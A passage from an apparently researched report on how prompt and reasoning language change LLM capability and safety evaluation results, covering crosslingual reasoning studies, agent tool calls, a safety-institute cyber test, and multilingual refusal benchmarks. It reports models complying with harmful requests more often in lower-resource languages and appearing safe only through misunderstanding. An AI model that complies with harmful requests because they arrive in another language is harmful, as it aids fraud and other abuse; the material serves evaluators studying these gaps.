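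A model that reasons in English can still keep some of the prompt's original wording. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a pattern it calls "quote-and-think". Given a Japanese maths problem about the rolls of fibre needed for a robe, the model reasoned in English but copied out the Japanese phrase for "half of that" and worked out that "that" meant the blue fibre before doing the arithmetic. If a model handled a Swahili request this way, it could reason in English and keep the name of the ward office unchanged.

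### Forcing the reasoning language

To control the reasoning language, researchers write the first few words of the model's thinking in the language they want and let the model continue. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this raised the rate at which the 32-billion-parameter model thought in the requested language from 46% to 98%. Researchers can also compare reasoning languages this way without changing the question.

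Tam and colleagues did this with four models on 500 maths problems, which they translated into seven languages with Google Translate. The table shows the percentage of Swahili problems that each model solved, and the average gain across all seven languages from reasoning in English.

| Model | Swahili problems, English reasoning | Swahili problems, Swahili reasoning | Gain from English, Swahili | Average gain, seven languages |
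|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.0 | 3.8 | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 52.4 | 14.6 | 37.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.4 | 29.6 | 42.8 | 11.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.8 | 55.6 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

The average gain from reasoning in English shrinks as the models get larger, though not smoothly, and the models differ in training as well as size. Qwen3-30B-A3B also uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it is in some ways smaller than its name suggests. The gain also varies widely by language. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained about 2 points or less on Chinese, Russian and Korean problems, and 43 points on Swahili ones. For languages with plenty of training text, the choice of reasoning language may soon stop mattering in maths, but these figures give no reason to expect that for Swahili.

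Qi and colleagues also report that larger models lose less accuracy, but how much less depends on the measure. On competition maths, forcing the language the model thinks in cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 17.4% to 8.3%, and that of the 32-billion one from 25.5% to 17.0%. Both lost about 9 points, which was about half of the smaller model's accuracy and a third of the larger one's.

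The effect also depends on the difficulty of the task. When Qi and colleagues forced the thinking language of the same 32-billion-parameter model, its score on school maths went from 70.2% to 71.7%, but its score on graduate-level science fell by 7 points. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found the same pattern in a different set of languages, including Danish, Hindi and Malayalam. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning in English had a much larger advantage on expert science questions than on school maths, except in Danish, where the gap stayed fairly small. Tests for dangerous capabilities tend to use hard tasks, so an evaluator who ran a pilot on easy ones could wrongly conclude that the reasoning language makes no difference.

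### How much of the loss comes from the question

A model that reasons in English still has to understand a question in Swahili. Tam and colleagues also used multiple-choice exam questions with translations that people had checked, and averaging over the four models allows a rough split of the loss:

- English questions: 83.0% correct
- Swahili questions with English reasoning: 48.8%
- Swahili questions with Swahili reasoning: 35.3%

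The models lost about 34 points when the question was in Swahili but they still reasoned in English, and a further 14 points when they also reasoned in Swahili. In Spanish, they lost nothing when only the question changed (83.8%) and about 5 points when the reasoning changed too. For a lower-resource language, then, most of the loss happens before the reasoning starts, and letting the model reason in English recovers only the smaller part.

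Saji and colleagues looked for this damage in the reasoning itself. When a model thinks in English about a Hindi or Swahili question, it has to translate the question first, and a mistake there carries into the rest of its reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini identify which of QwQ-32B's wrong answers came from such a mistake. On school maths, the share was 77% in the lower-resource languages and 30% in the higher-resource ones. On expert science questions, the shares were 44% and 33% respectively, presumably because a model can get a hard question wrong in many other ways.

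These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. If a model solved 80% of Swahili sums while reasoning in English, and mistranslation caused 77% of its failures, eliminating mistranslation would raise its score to about 95%. The same models usually got fewer questions right when they reasoned in the question's own language. Doing so would avoid the translation errors, as Saji and colleagues point out, but it would usually add a larger number of reasoning errors.

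This is awkward for the evaluator. Reasoning in English gives the better score on average, but a fraudster who speaks some English could avoid some of its failures by rephrasing the request or translating it properly first.

### Time to think, and training in English

A small amount of reasoning training in English also improves a model's reasoning in other languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* tests s1, a family of multilingual Qwen models given extra training on 1,000 worked examples, all in English. This training raised the share of Swahili school maths problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved from 40% to 57%. Improving a model's reasoning about Swahili material may therefore not require reasoning examples in Swahili.

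Training on far more English and Chinese examples seems to have hurt performance in other languages. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from about 800,000 such examples, solved 38% of the Swahili problems and 14% of the Telugu ones, although it is more than twice the size of the s1 model. The proposed explanation is that heavy training in two languages made the model forget others, which is plausible, but nobody ran an experiment to isolate that effect.

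Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model is allowed. When the 14-billion-parameter s1 model could write up to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning instead of 500, its average score in languages other than English rose by 9.4 points. Models with 3 billion parameters or more benefited, while the smallest, at 1.5 billion, barely did. Reasoning in higher-resource languages took fewer tokens, so a test with the same token limit in every language constrains lower-resource languages more. A low score in one of them may partly reflect the model running out of tokens.

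### Training a model to think in Japanese

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) asked whether training could remove the disadvantage of reasoning in a language other than English. Jinnai took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that already had extra training on a large amount of Japanese text, and rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. Within a few hundred training steps, the model reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the instructions were entirely in English.

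The same procedure failed on the original Qwen model. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 samples of its thinking contained any Japanese, and those came from tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese output. Rewards can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, and this one hardly ever thought in Japanese. For the same reason, a general model would probably need a lot of extra Swahili text before rewards could get it to think in Swahili. A small-time fraudster couldn't do that, but a company that serves East Africa perhaps could.

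On most English tests of maths, science and code, the new model did about as well as related models that reason in English, but it did worse on the Japanese versions of the science and maths tests. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English, even though the reasoning was in Japanese.

Reasoning in Japanese did not help with Japanese culture either. On a test of everyday Japanese moral judgements, the new model scored 86.7%, compared with 88.3% for the Japanese-trained model it came from and 70.8% for the original Qwen. On a test of cultural bias, it scored 85.8%, compared with 97.9% for the Japanese-trained model and 92.9% for the original Qwen. The new model's training was heavy on maths and code, which may have eroded its social judgement, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning language. But they do suggest that the large improvement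 over the original Qwen on the moral test came from training on more Japanese text rather than from reasoning in Japanese.

Other evidence on cultural questions also gives evaluators no reason to require Swahili thinking in addition to Swahili questions. Tam and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the local language benefits cultural tasks, but they report average gains of only 1.0 point for southern Europe and 2.9 points for Oceania. In the s1 models, longer thinking did not consistently help outside science and maths, and it sometimes hurt on questions about cultural common sense. The local-language advantage in INCLUDE-2.0 came from changing the language of the questions.

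Tam and colleagues found that the language a model reasoned in had a small effect on how often it gave harmful answers. They sent four models translated versions of 2,000 requests that had triggered a moderation filter. In six of the seven languages, the harmful-response rate differed by 1 percentage point or less between English and local-language reasoning. In Russian, it was 16.1% with Russian reasoning and 11.5% with English reasoning. Their claim that reasoning outside English makes models safer is based mainly on two models and four languages, where the differences were between 1 and 3.5 points.

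Jinnai's automatic check counted a sample of thinking as Japanese if it contained a single character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts. By that standard, the original Qwen model reasoned in Japanese on 34% of the Japanese science questions. But English thinking that quoted a few words of the question would also pass, so a better check would measure how much of the text is in each language.

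All of these experiments used open-weight models, most with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't write the opening of a commercial model's thinking, and often see only a summary of it, so they can't run the same test on the strongest models. The trend with size suggests that reasoning in English would help those models only a little in Spanish or Korean, but it could still help a lot in Swahili. Their developers could test this more easily than anyone else.

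### Acting through tools

An agent, a model that can use software tools as well as write text, has more places where languages can mix. Suppose the agent in the notice case can search the web and look up records about local government. The request is in Swahili, but the descriptions that explain each tool to the model are in English, because programmers usually write them that way. The web pages it finds may be in either language. The model also has to fill in each tool's parameters, the values that tell the software what to do, and these may have to be in a particular language.

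Suppose the records tool accepts only "ward", "district" or "region" as the type of area. The model understands the request and picks the right tool, but the call fails because it enters *kata*, the Swahili word for ward. With the search tool, the model can make the opposite mistake. If it reasons in English and types an English translation of the office's name, the search may miss every page that uses the Swahili name. One parameter needs English and the other needs Swahili, so no single instruction about language covers both.

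Such slips add up over a long task. If each call succeeds 98% of the time with English requests and 95% with Swahili ones, and one failed call ruins the task, then an agent that needs ten calls finishes 82% of its tasks in English and 60% in Swahili. Real agents can often read an error message and try again, which would shrink the gap. But a search that returns the wrong pages may produce no error message, so the agent has no signal to retry.

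An evaluator can tell a misplaced Swahili word from a failure to understand the task by reading the log of tool calls, but not from the final score alone. METR's guidelines would presumably class the rejected *kata* as a spurious failure, since listing the accepted values in the error message would fix it. An evaluator who counted it as a real failure would understate what the fraudster could get from the same agent after a minute's work.

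### Documents that disagree

The language of the request matters far more when an agent has to handle conflicting sources than it does on simple tasks. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built about 12,000 questions from Wikipedia, each about a fact that appears in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition but is missing from the English one. The model receives the documents from both editions in random order and a question in one of the two languages. To keep models from answering from memory, they used only facts more recent than each model's training data and dropped any question the model could answer without the documents.

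When the English document merely lacked the fact, five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, found it in the other document about equally often whichever language the question was in. Three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points better when the question was in the language of the document that held the answer.

Ki and colleagues then had a language model plant a contradiction in the English document, such as a different date, number or name. Every model favoured the document in the language of the question. On average, the eight models gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that fact's language than when it was in English. To check whether this preference was specific to English, the researchers swapped the roles of the documents. With the original fact now in the English document, GPT-5.5 gave it 76.5% of the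 time when the question was in English and 20.4% of the time when the question was in the other language and the documents were the same.

Prompt language mattered far less in Zhan and colleagues' short tasks, which had a single source and a clear answer. Ki and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as how local the topic was, and found that none accounted for the effect.

In the notice case, suppose an old English page gives a charge of 5,000 shillings and a newer Swahili page gives 3,000. An agent that receives its request in English will probably use the old figure, and a reviewer who knows the town will mark the notice as unconvincing. The evaluator would record a lack of local knowledge, although the model had access to the right figure and would probably have used it if the request had been in Swahili. If the English page were the newer one, a Swahili request would probably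 lead the agent to use the outdated figure.

The planted contradictions are cleaner than real ones. Wikipedia articles look alike, and nothing told the model which version to trust, while real web pages carry dates and official names that a strong agent could use. The effect in ordinary searches could therefore be well below 56 points. Fine-tuning also reduces the effect, at least in small models. Ki and colleagues used it to cut the gap in the three open-weight models from about 60 points to less than 5. Their method requires correct answers during training, which an evaluator could supply for a benchmark but a fraudster could not supply for an unfamiliar town. Asking the same question in both languages is much easier, and a difference between the answers would at least reveal the conflict.

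### A cybersecurity test in Japanese and Korean

Governments have tried to measure directly how prompt language affects a dangerous capability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, published *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The paper describes the network's second joint exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages and whether a model's cybersecurity skill changes when the tasks are not in English.

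The network tested Mistral Large, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 security challenges, and a 13,000-prompt benchmark that France had developed for internal use. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks into their own languages. The UK institute ran both benchmarks in its open-source testing software, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 100 messages per attempt. Members then read the records of the model's actions, and Japan compared the Cybench results in Japanese and English.

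The network's summary gives no cybersecurity score for any language, so it neither reports a language gap nor rules one out. Its conclusions are about method, namely that members could review results faster than in their pilot exercise the previous November because they had agreed on prompts and shared the same software from the start. The summary's total of 800 Cybench attempts covers 40 tasks attempted ten times each in English and Korean, which leaves out the Japanese runs. For the French benchmark, it lists 13,000 prompts with ten attempts each but gives no breakdown by language.

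Even with the scores, the Cybench comparison could have detected only a fairly large gap. With 400 attempts in each language and a success rate of around 20%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 5.5 percentage points on these 40 tasks. A conclusion about cybersecurity tasks in general would be even less certain, because the effect of language could vary widely between challenges.

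The benchmark's difficulty also limits the comparison, because a model that solves very few tasks in English has little room to score lower in Korean, and one that solves nearly all of them has little room to score higher. Cybench may have been too hard for some models in early 2025, but later slides from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, describe its scores as saturated. Repeating the exercise with a current model would require harder tasks.

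Translating the tasks also mainly changes the language of the instructions, because the code, commands and error messages in such challenges remain largely in English. Japanese and Korean are also among the easier cases. In the forced-reasoning experiments, making QwQ-32B think in Japanese or Korean lowered its maths score by less than 3 points, compared with 12 for Swahili and 19 for Telugu. If the network had found no gap in Korean, an evaluator working in Swahili could not have relied on that result.

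## Refusals, and harmless answers that are not refusals

Weak language skills can look like good behaviour on a refusal test, as they would have when Gaikwad's model could not write the song lyrics in Yoruba. If an evaluator asks for the forged notice in Swahili and counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses gets the same score as one that misreads the request and gives general advice on paying local charges.

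### Three conditions for a harmful answer

A model gives a harmful answer only when it understands the request, goes along with it and manages to write something the user could use. The harmful-response rate is therefore a product of three shares:

harmful-response rate = u × w × r

Here u is the share of requests that the model understands. Its willingness, w, is the share of understood requests that it tries to fulfil instead of refusing, and r is the share of those attempts that produce a usable reply. The term "willingness" refers only to this frequency and implies nothing about motives. The formula holds even if the three shares are related, because w is calculated only from understood requests and r only from attempts.

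Every other answer is either a refusal or a language failure:

refusal rate = u × (1 − w)

language-failure rate = (1 − u) + u × w × (1 − r)

The table works through three cases with invented inputs.

| Invented case | Understands (u) | Willing (w) | Usable reply (r) | Harmful | Refused | Language failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Weaker language | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 17% | 16% | 67% |
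| Weaker language, better model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 54% | 38% | 8% |

The model is more willing to help in the weaker language, but its harmful-response rate there is less than half the rate in English because it misunderstands most requests and garbles many of its replies. An evaluator who reported only the harmful-response rate would conclude that the model is safer in the weaker language. If a later model understood 95% of requests and wrote usable replies 95% of the time, the harmful-response rate in that language would rise to 54% even if willingness stayed the same.

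The refusal rate alone misleads in the other direction, by overstating how much of the refusal training is lost. It falls from 59% to 16%, but the model still refuses 40% of the requests it understands, compared with 60% in English.

These distinctions are slightly less clear in real models. A model may refuse a request it has not understood, perhaps because of one alarming word, and a grader would record an ordinary refusal.

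### Low harm without refusal

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) of the National University of Singapore put the same 296 harmful requests to ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request named a web page, and the model, acting as a simple agent, could fetch the page or decline. GPT-4o judged the answers that followed a fetch. To measure comprehension separately from harm, the researchers also had the models summarise the goal of each request in English, without tools.

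Four smaller open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. Their harmful-response rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. Refusals stayed near 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The apparent gain in safety is about as large as the rise in unusable answers, and none of it came from more refusals.

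Comprehension fell much further than harm, which the formula doesn't allow if the probe measured u correctly. This is probably because the fetched page stayed in English. The small models answered in English 71% of the time when the request was in Igbo or Swahili, so they could work from the page without being able to state what the user wanted. Excluding copyright requests, harm on requests that the models had understood in the probe was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. On requests they had not understood, it was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the lower-resource languages, which is still high. A comprehension check on the request alone can therefore understate what an agent can do when it has other material to work from.

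Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner contrast in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers scored a sample of about 120 answers per model and language. The table shows the results for three of the models, as percentages of all answers scored.

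| Model | English: understood / refused / harmful | Pidgin: understood / refused / harmful | Yoruba: understood / refused / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99 / 34 / 13 | 87 / 27 / 28 | 8 / 1 / 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 47 / 18 | 55 / 37 / 23 | 72 / 1 / 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98 / 69 / 13 | 98 / 67 / 12 | 92 / 55 / 6 |

Qwen3-32B understood most of the Pidgin requests, and its harm rate in Pidgin was twice its rate in English. It understood almost nothing in Yoruba, so it neither refused nor gave harmful answers. GPT-4o mini did understand Yoruba, but it almost stopped refusing and gave harmful answers 41% of the time. Of the three models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low harm rate in Yoruba that looks like real safety, because it understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half.

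GPT-4o mini's 50% comprehension score in English must be too low. The annotators judged comprehension from the answers, and a short refusal shows little of it, so the 47% of prompts that the model refused probably explain most of the shortfall. Gemini's refusals evidently did not lower its score in the same way, perhaps because they included more explanation. Comprehension scores judged from answers are least reliable for models that refuse often.

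Models that handle images as well as text show the same pattern. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) sent harmful text requests to PALO, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned languages other than English late in training, mostly from translated examples. It gave unsafe answers to 6% of requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, far fewer than in English, but it also refused few requests in those languages. It often replied with filler or described pictures that did not exist. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data at every stage of training, gave the fewest unsafe answers in English (3%) and the most in Bengali (16%) and Hindi (13%). The two models had different safety training, so the comparison can't prove that better Bengali caused the harm,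 but it fits the invented case in which harm rises to 54%.

### Harm when the model understands

Nawal and colleagues also tested four closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. These models understood far more than the small ones did, and their harm rate was higher outside English, averaging 46.5% of fetched requests in English, 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. Refusals made up between 66% and 92% of their harmless answers, depending on the language.

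Those figures leave out the agent's earlier chance to refuse by not fetching the page. The closed-weight models fetched 39.1% of the pages named in harmful English requests and 70.9% of those named in lower-resource ones. They fetched pages for harmless requests about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, so a general increase in tool use doesn't explain the gap. The share of all harmful requests that led to a fetch and then a harmful answer rose from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

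Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to roughly 29% of all requests in English and roughly 49% in Lao. The share rose because the model fetched only 39.5% of the pages in English but every page in Lao. Among requests where it fetched the page, its harm rate fell from 73.5% in English to 48.5% in Lao, so that rate alone would make the model look safer in Lao.

The extra fetches also mean that the English and Igbo harm rates describe different sets of requests. Nawal and colleagues therefore looked only at requests that each model had already fetched in English. On those requests, the harm rate in the closed-weight models rose from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9%, depending on the language, so the rise can't be explained by different requests getting through.

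The language of the answer had a separate effect. The request was in English, the page was translated, and the model had to answer in either English or the page's language. Requiring Chinese or Hindi raised harm in the closed-weight models by 12.3 percentage points, while requiring Igbo or Swahili raised it by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to answer in English. Response language mattered most for skill in the short tasks of Zhan and colleagues, and here it also changed refusal. An English-only refusal test would miss mixed conditions like these, such as an English request for a Swahili notice.

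These rates are high, even in English, because the models had just read a relevant page, so the levels don't apply to ordinary chat. Native speakers checked samples of the harm labels in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in the four lower-resource languages.

### Registering harm without refusing

A model may understand a harmful request in Swahili but refuse it less often than in English. Refusal rates alone don't show whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and answered anyway.

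Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined the internals of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first measured refusals in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in higher-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in lower-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the lower-resource group, so they were not just failing to understand requests and refusing at random. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests, Llama-3.1-8B 38.6% and Qwen2.5-7B 22.9%.

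As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten higher-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction v that points from harmless towards harmful. A new request x gets a harmfulness score, which measures how far its activations h(x) lie along that direction:

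s(x) = h(x) · v

If harmful and harmless Swahili requests get different scores, the model has information about harm in Swahili even when it does not refuse. To measure the difference, Aziz and colleagues used the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. This chance is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate the two kinds perfectly. It was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in the worst cases.

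However, harmful requests scored lower overall in the lower-resource languages. In an invented example, a model tends to refuse when the score passes 5. Harmful English requests average 8 and harmless ones 2, while harmful Swahili requests average 4 and harmless ones 1. The score still separates harmful from harmless Swahili requests well, but most of the harmful ones score below 5, so the model tends not to refuse them. When the researchers strengthened this signal for requests that a small classifier flagged as harmful, average refusal in the lower-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose only to 12.7%. This is good evidence that the signal affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

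The paper's title slightly overstates this result. The signal was weaker in some languages, and about a third of harmful requests still got no refusal after the repair. Aziz and colleagues also counted refusals, not harmful answers, so some of the unrefused requests must have ended in language failures. They tested three small models, and larger ones may work differently. But the result fits Onuoha and colleagues' finding that there is little refusal data for Swahili and Hausa. Models' ability to recognise harm seems to carry over between languages more easily than their habit of refusing harmful requests.

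A high refusal rate does not always mean that a model recognizes harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, almost twice its rate in Swahili, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. The model hardly distinguished between the two. Without the harmless requests as a control, an evaluator would not have noticed this and might have credited the higher refusal rate to better safety training.

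### Reporting three outcomes together

Several groups now report refusal, harm and language failure side by side. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested 16 models on harmful requests in English and African languages, and had GPT-4.1 label each answer as refused, harmful or deflected. A deflected answer neither helps nor refuses, and typically misses the point of the request. On average, from English to six African languages:

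- Harmful answers went from 15.8% to 17.2%.
- Refusals went from 78.1% to 62.7%.
- Deflections went from 6.1% to 20.1%.

The models refused a fifth less often in the African languages, with a drop in 14 of the 16 models. An evaluator who reported only harm would still conclude that language hardly matters.

These three figures give a rough estimate of willingness, called the compliance share. It is the percentage of harmful answers among harmful answers and refusals combined, leaving out the answers that missed the point. In the invented English case it is 39%, close to the true willingness of 40%. In the weaker language it is 51% against a true 60%, so the estimate is too low when a model writes poorly. The table shows the compliance share for six of the models.

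| Model | Harmful: English → African (%) | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) | Compliance share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 → 38.1 | 56.3 → 17.8 | 3.8 → 44.1 | 41 → 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 | 15 → 43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 | 6 → 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4 | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 | 3 → 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 | 12 → 9 |
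| Grok-4 | 23.1 → 9.0 | 72.1 → 78.7 | 4.8 → 12.3 | 24 → 10 |

Judged by its harm rate, GPT-3.5 looks very slightly safer in the African languages, but it was much more likely to comply when it engaged with a request. Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.8 were less likely to comply.

Deflections can be deliberate evasions or language failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful requests in English, a language it certainly understands, so many of those answers were probably deliberate evasions. Nawal and colleagues also had difficulty separating the two in an automated audit of their small models' harmless answers. When those models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, 17.9% of the harmless answers were refusals and 79.2% were language failures. The figure for failures drops to 62.5% if vague answers, which may be a way of withholding help, aren't counted.

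Harmless requests help show how much of the extra deflection is evasion, since they contain nothing for a model to evade. Akinode and colleagues also gave eight of the models harmless requests, and deflection averaged about 13% in English and 28% in the six African languages. This 15-point rise is almost the same as the rise on harmful requests, which suggests that most of the extra deflection comes from weak language skills.

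Three native speakers of each language also labelled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful requests. The last column again shows harmful answers as a share of harmful answers and refusals combined.

| Language | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) | Deflected (%) | Compliance share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 32 |
| Hausa | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 | 53 |
| Chichewa | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 53 |
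| Yoruba | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 56 |
| Igbo | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 | 45 |
| Amharic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 | 59 |

Amharic is the safest of the six languages by harm alone but the least safe by compliance share, while Swahili moves from the middle to the safest. The exact order is uncertain because Amharic's compliance share is based on the minority of requests that the models engaged with, and those may be simpler or more blatant than the rest. Still, few readers who saw all the Amharic figures would call the models safe in that language.

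In the same benchmark, harmful answers appear to have risen from one Grok model to the next only because the newer model understood more of what users asked. On 343 requests about African settings, Grok-3 gave harmful answers to 13.1% of the Amharic versions and deflected 50.2%. The newer Grok-4.3 gave harmful answers to 18.4% and deflected 27.4%. Refusals also rose, from 36.7% to 54.2%, and harmful answers stayed at about 25% of the responses that were not deflections, so the newer model was no more willing to help. GPT-4.1 labeled the answers and agreed with native speakers on only 57% of the Amharic ones, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

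*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for ten pairs of country and language, including the United States, France, India and the United Arab Emirates. Its harmful requests are written around each country's own institutions. Besides the harm rate, it measures a "neutral-safe rate", the share of answers that are irrelevant or incoherent. For ten large general-purpose models this rate was close to zero, so their harmless answers were almost all refusals. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with higher neutral-safe rates tended to have lower harm rates (a correlation of −0.81). Part of that is arithmetic, because the same answer can't count towards both rates. But four of seven local models with harm rates below 35% gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had a harm rate of 8.0% and scored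 near chance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The ten large models understood the requests in all ten languages that Choi and colleagues tested, yet some of them deflected often in *TukaBench*. The languages probably explain the difference, because none of those ten is as poorly resourced as Igbo or Chichewa. The categories also differ, since Choi and colleagues count partial or indirect guidance as unsafe, while *TukaBench* could count it as a deflection.

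Dropping the requests that cause trouble and comparing languages on the rest changes what the test measures. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 harmful requests and kept only the 190 that passed automatic checks, including one on meaning, in all nine versions. The filter kept 39 of 48 cybercrime requests, 3 of 20 about chemical or biological harm, and none of 45 about copyright. The refusal rate on the 190 therefore gives almost no information about requests involving chemical weapons. Two judge models also agreed with human graders more closely on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was harmful, which is another reason to report refusal and harmfulness separately.

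### Models that are least safe in English

Nearly all the evidence so far gives an evaluator reason to suspect low harm in a weaker language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, supply the main evidence that the suspicion is sometimes wrong. (They are a different group from the one behind *The Masked Advantage*.) They tested 61 configurations of closed models from five developers on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten attempts at each prompt, and collected 1.9 million answers. To separate the reasons for a harmful answer, they extended the kind of exam model that *The Masked Advantage* used:

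P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

The terms are:

- θ is the model's robustness, its general tendency to answer safely.
- δ adjusts that robustness for one language. A negative value means the model is less safe there than in English.
- β is prompt hardness, how difficult the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is language difficulty, which applies to every model and every request in that language.
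- τ is the prompt-specific gap, the extra difficulty of one request in one language.
- α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. As an invented example, if α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. If γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.7 in Swahili, the rate there drops to 73%. If δ is also +1.5, the rate rises to 92%, so the model answers safely more often in Swahili than in English even though the request is harder to handle in Swahili.

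Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English: all 16 from the Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the rate of harmful answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The statistical model does not distinguish refusals from confused but harmless answers, since both count as safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mini check the Grok family's safe answers for signs of incomprehension, which it found in only 2.2%. Even if all of those answers had been harmful, Grok's rate of harmful answers would still have been well below its English rate in Bengali. People then read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the lower-resource languages.

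*TukaBench* supports this for other languages. Grok-4 gave fewer harmful answers and refused more often in the African languages than in English. If it had been failing at the languages, its refusal rate would have fallen too.

Twenty-two of 61 overstates how common the pattern is, though, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 underlying models, each tested at several settings for how randomly it picks its words. The 16 Grok configurations are presumably four models. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages. The check for incomprehension covered only Grok.

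Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second set of prompts, and again 22 configurations (this time out of 53) were least safe in English. Eight GPT configurations were new to this group, and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it. Nobody has explained why some configurations are least safe in English. Both sets of prompts were first written in English, and a request may lose some of its force in translation. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the cause, partly because the pattern recurred on the second set, whose creators used Google Translate rather than native-speaker translators.

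Models can also be safer on average in a language and still handle particular requests badly. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models' answers also varied more between attempts in lower-resource languages. If a model gives a harmful answer to a Swahili request one time in ten, an evaluator who sends the request once will usually record a refusal.

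The direction of the gap can differ between versions of one product. Choi and colleagues tested Grok-4.20, which is newer than the versions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the American requests, which were in English, and to between 21.1% and 48.2% of the requests for each of the other nine countries. Each country had its own set of requests, selected to be difficult, so the test does not isolate language. But the ten large models averaged 34.5% on the American requests and 44.8% overall, a difference far too small to explain Grok's. An evaluator who had learned from the older versions that Grok was least safe in English, and so tested the new one only in English, would have recorded a harm rate of 3%.

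## Errors from translation and grading

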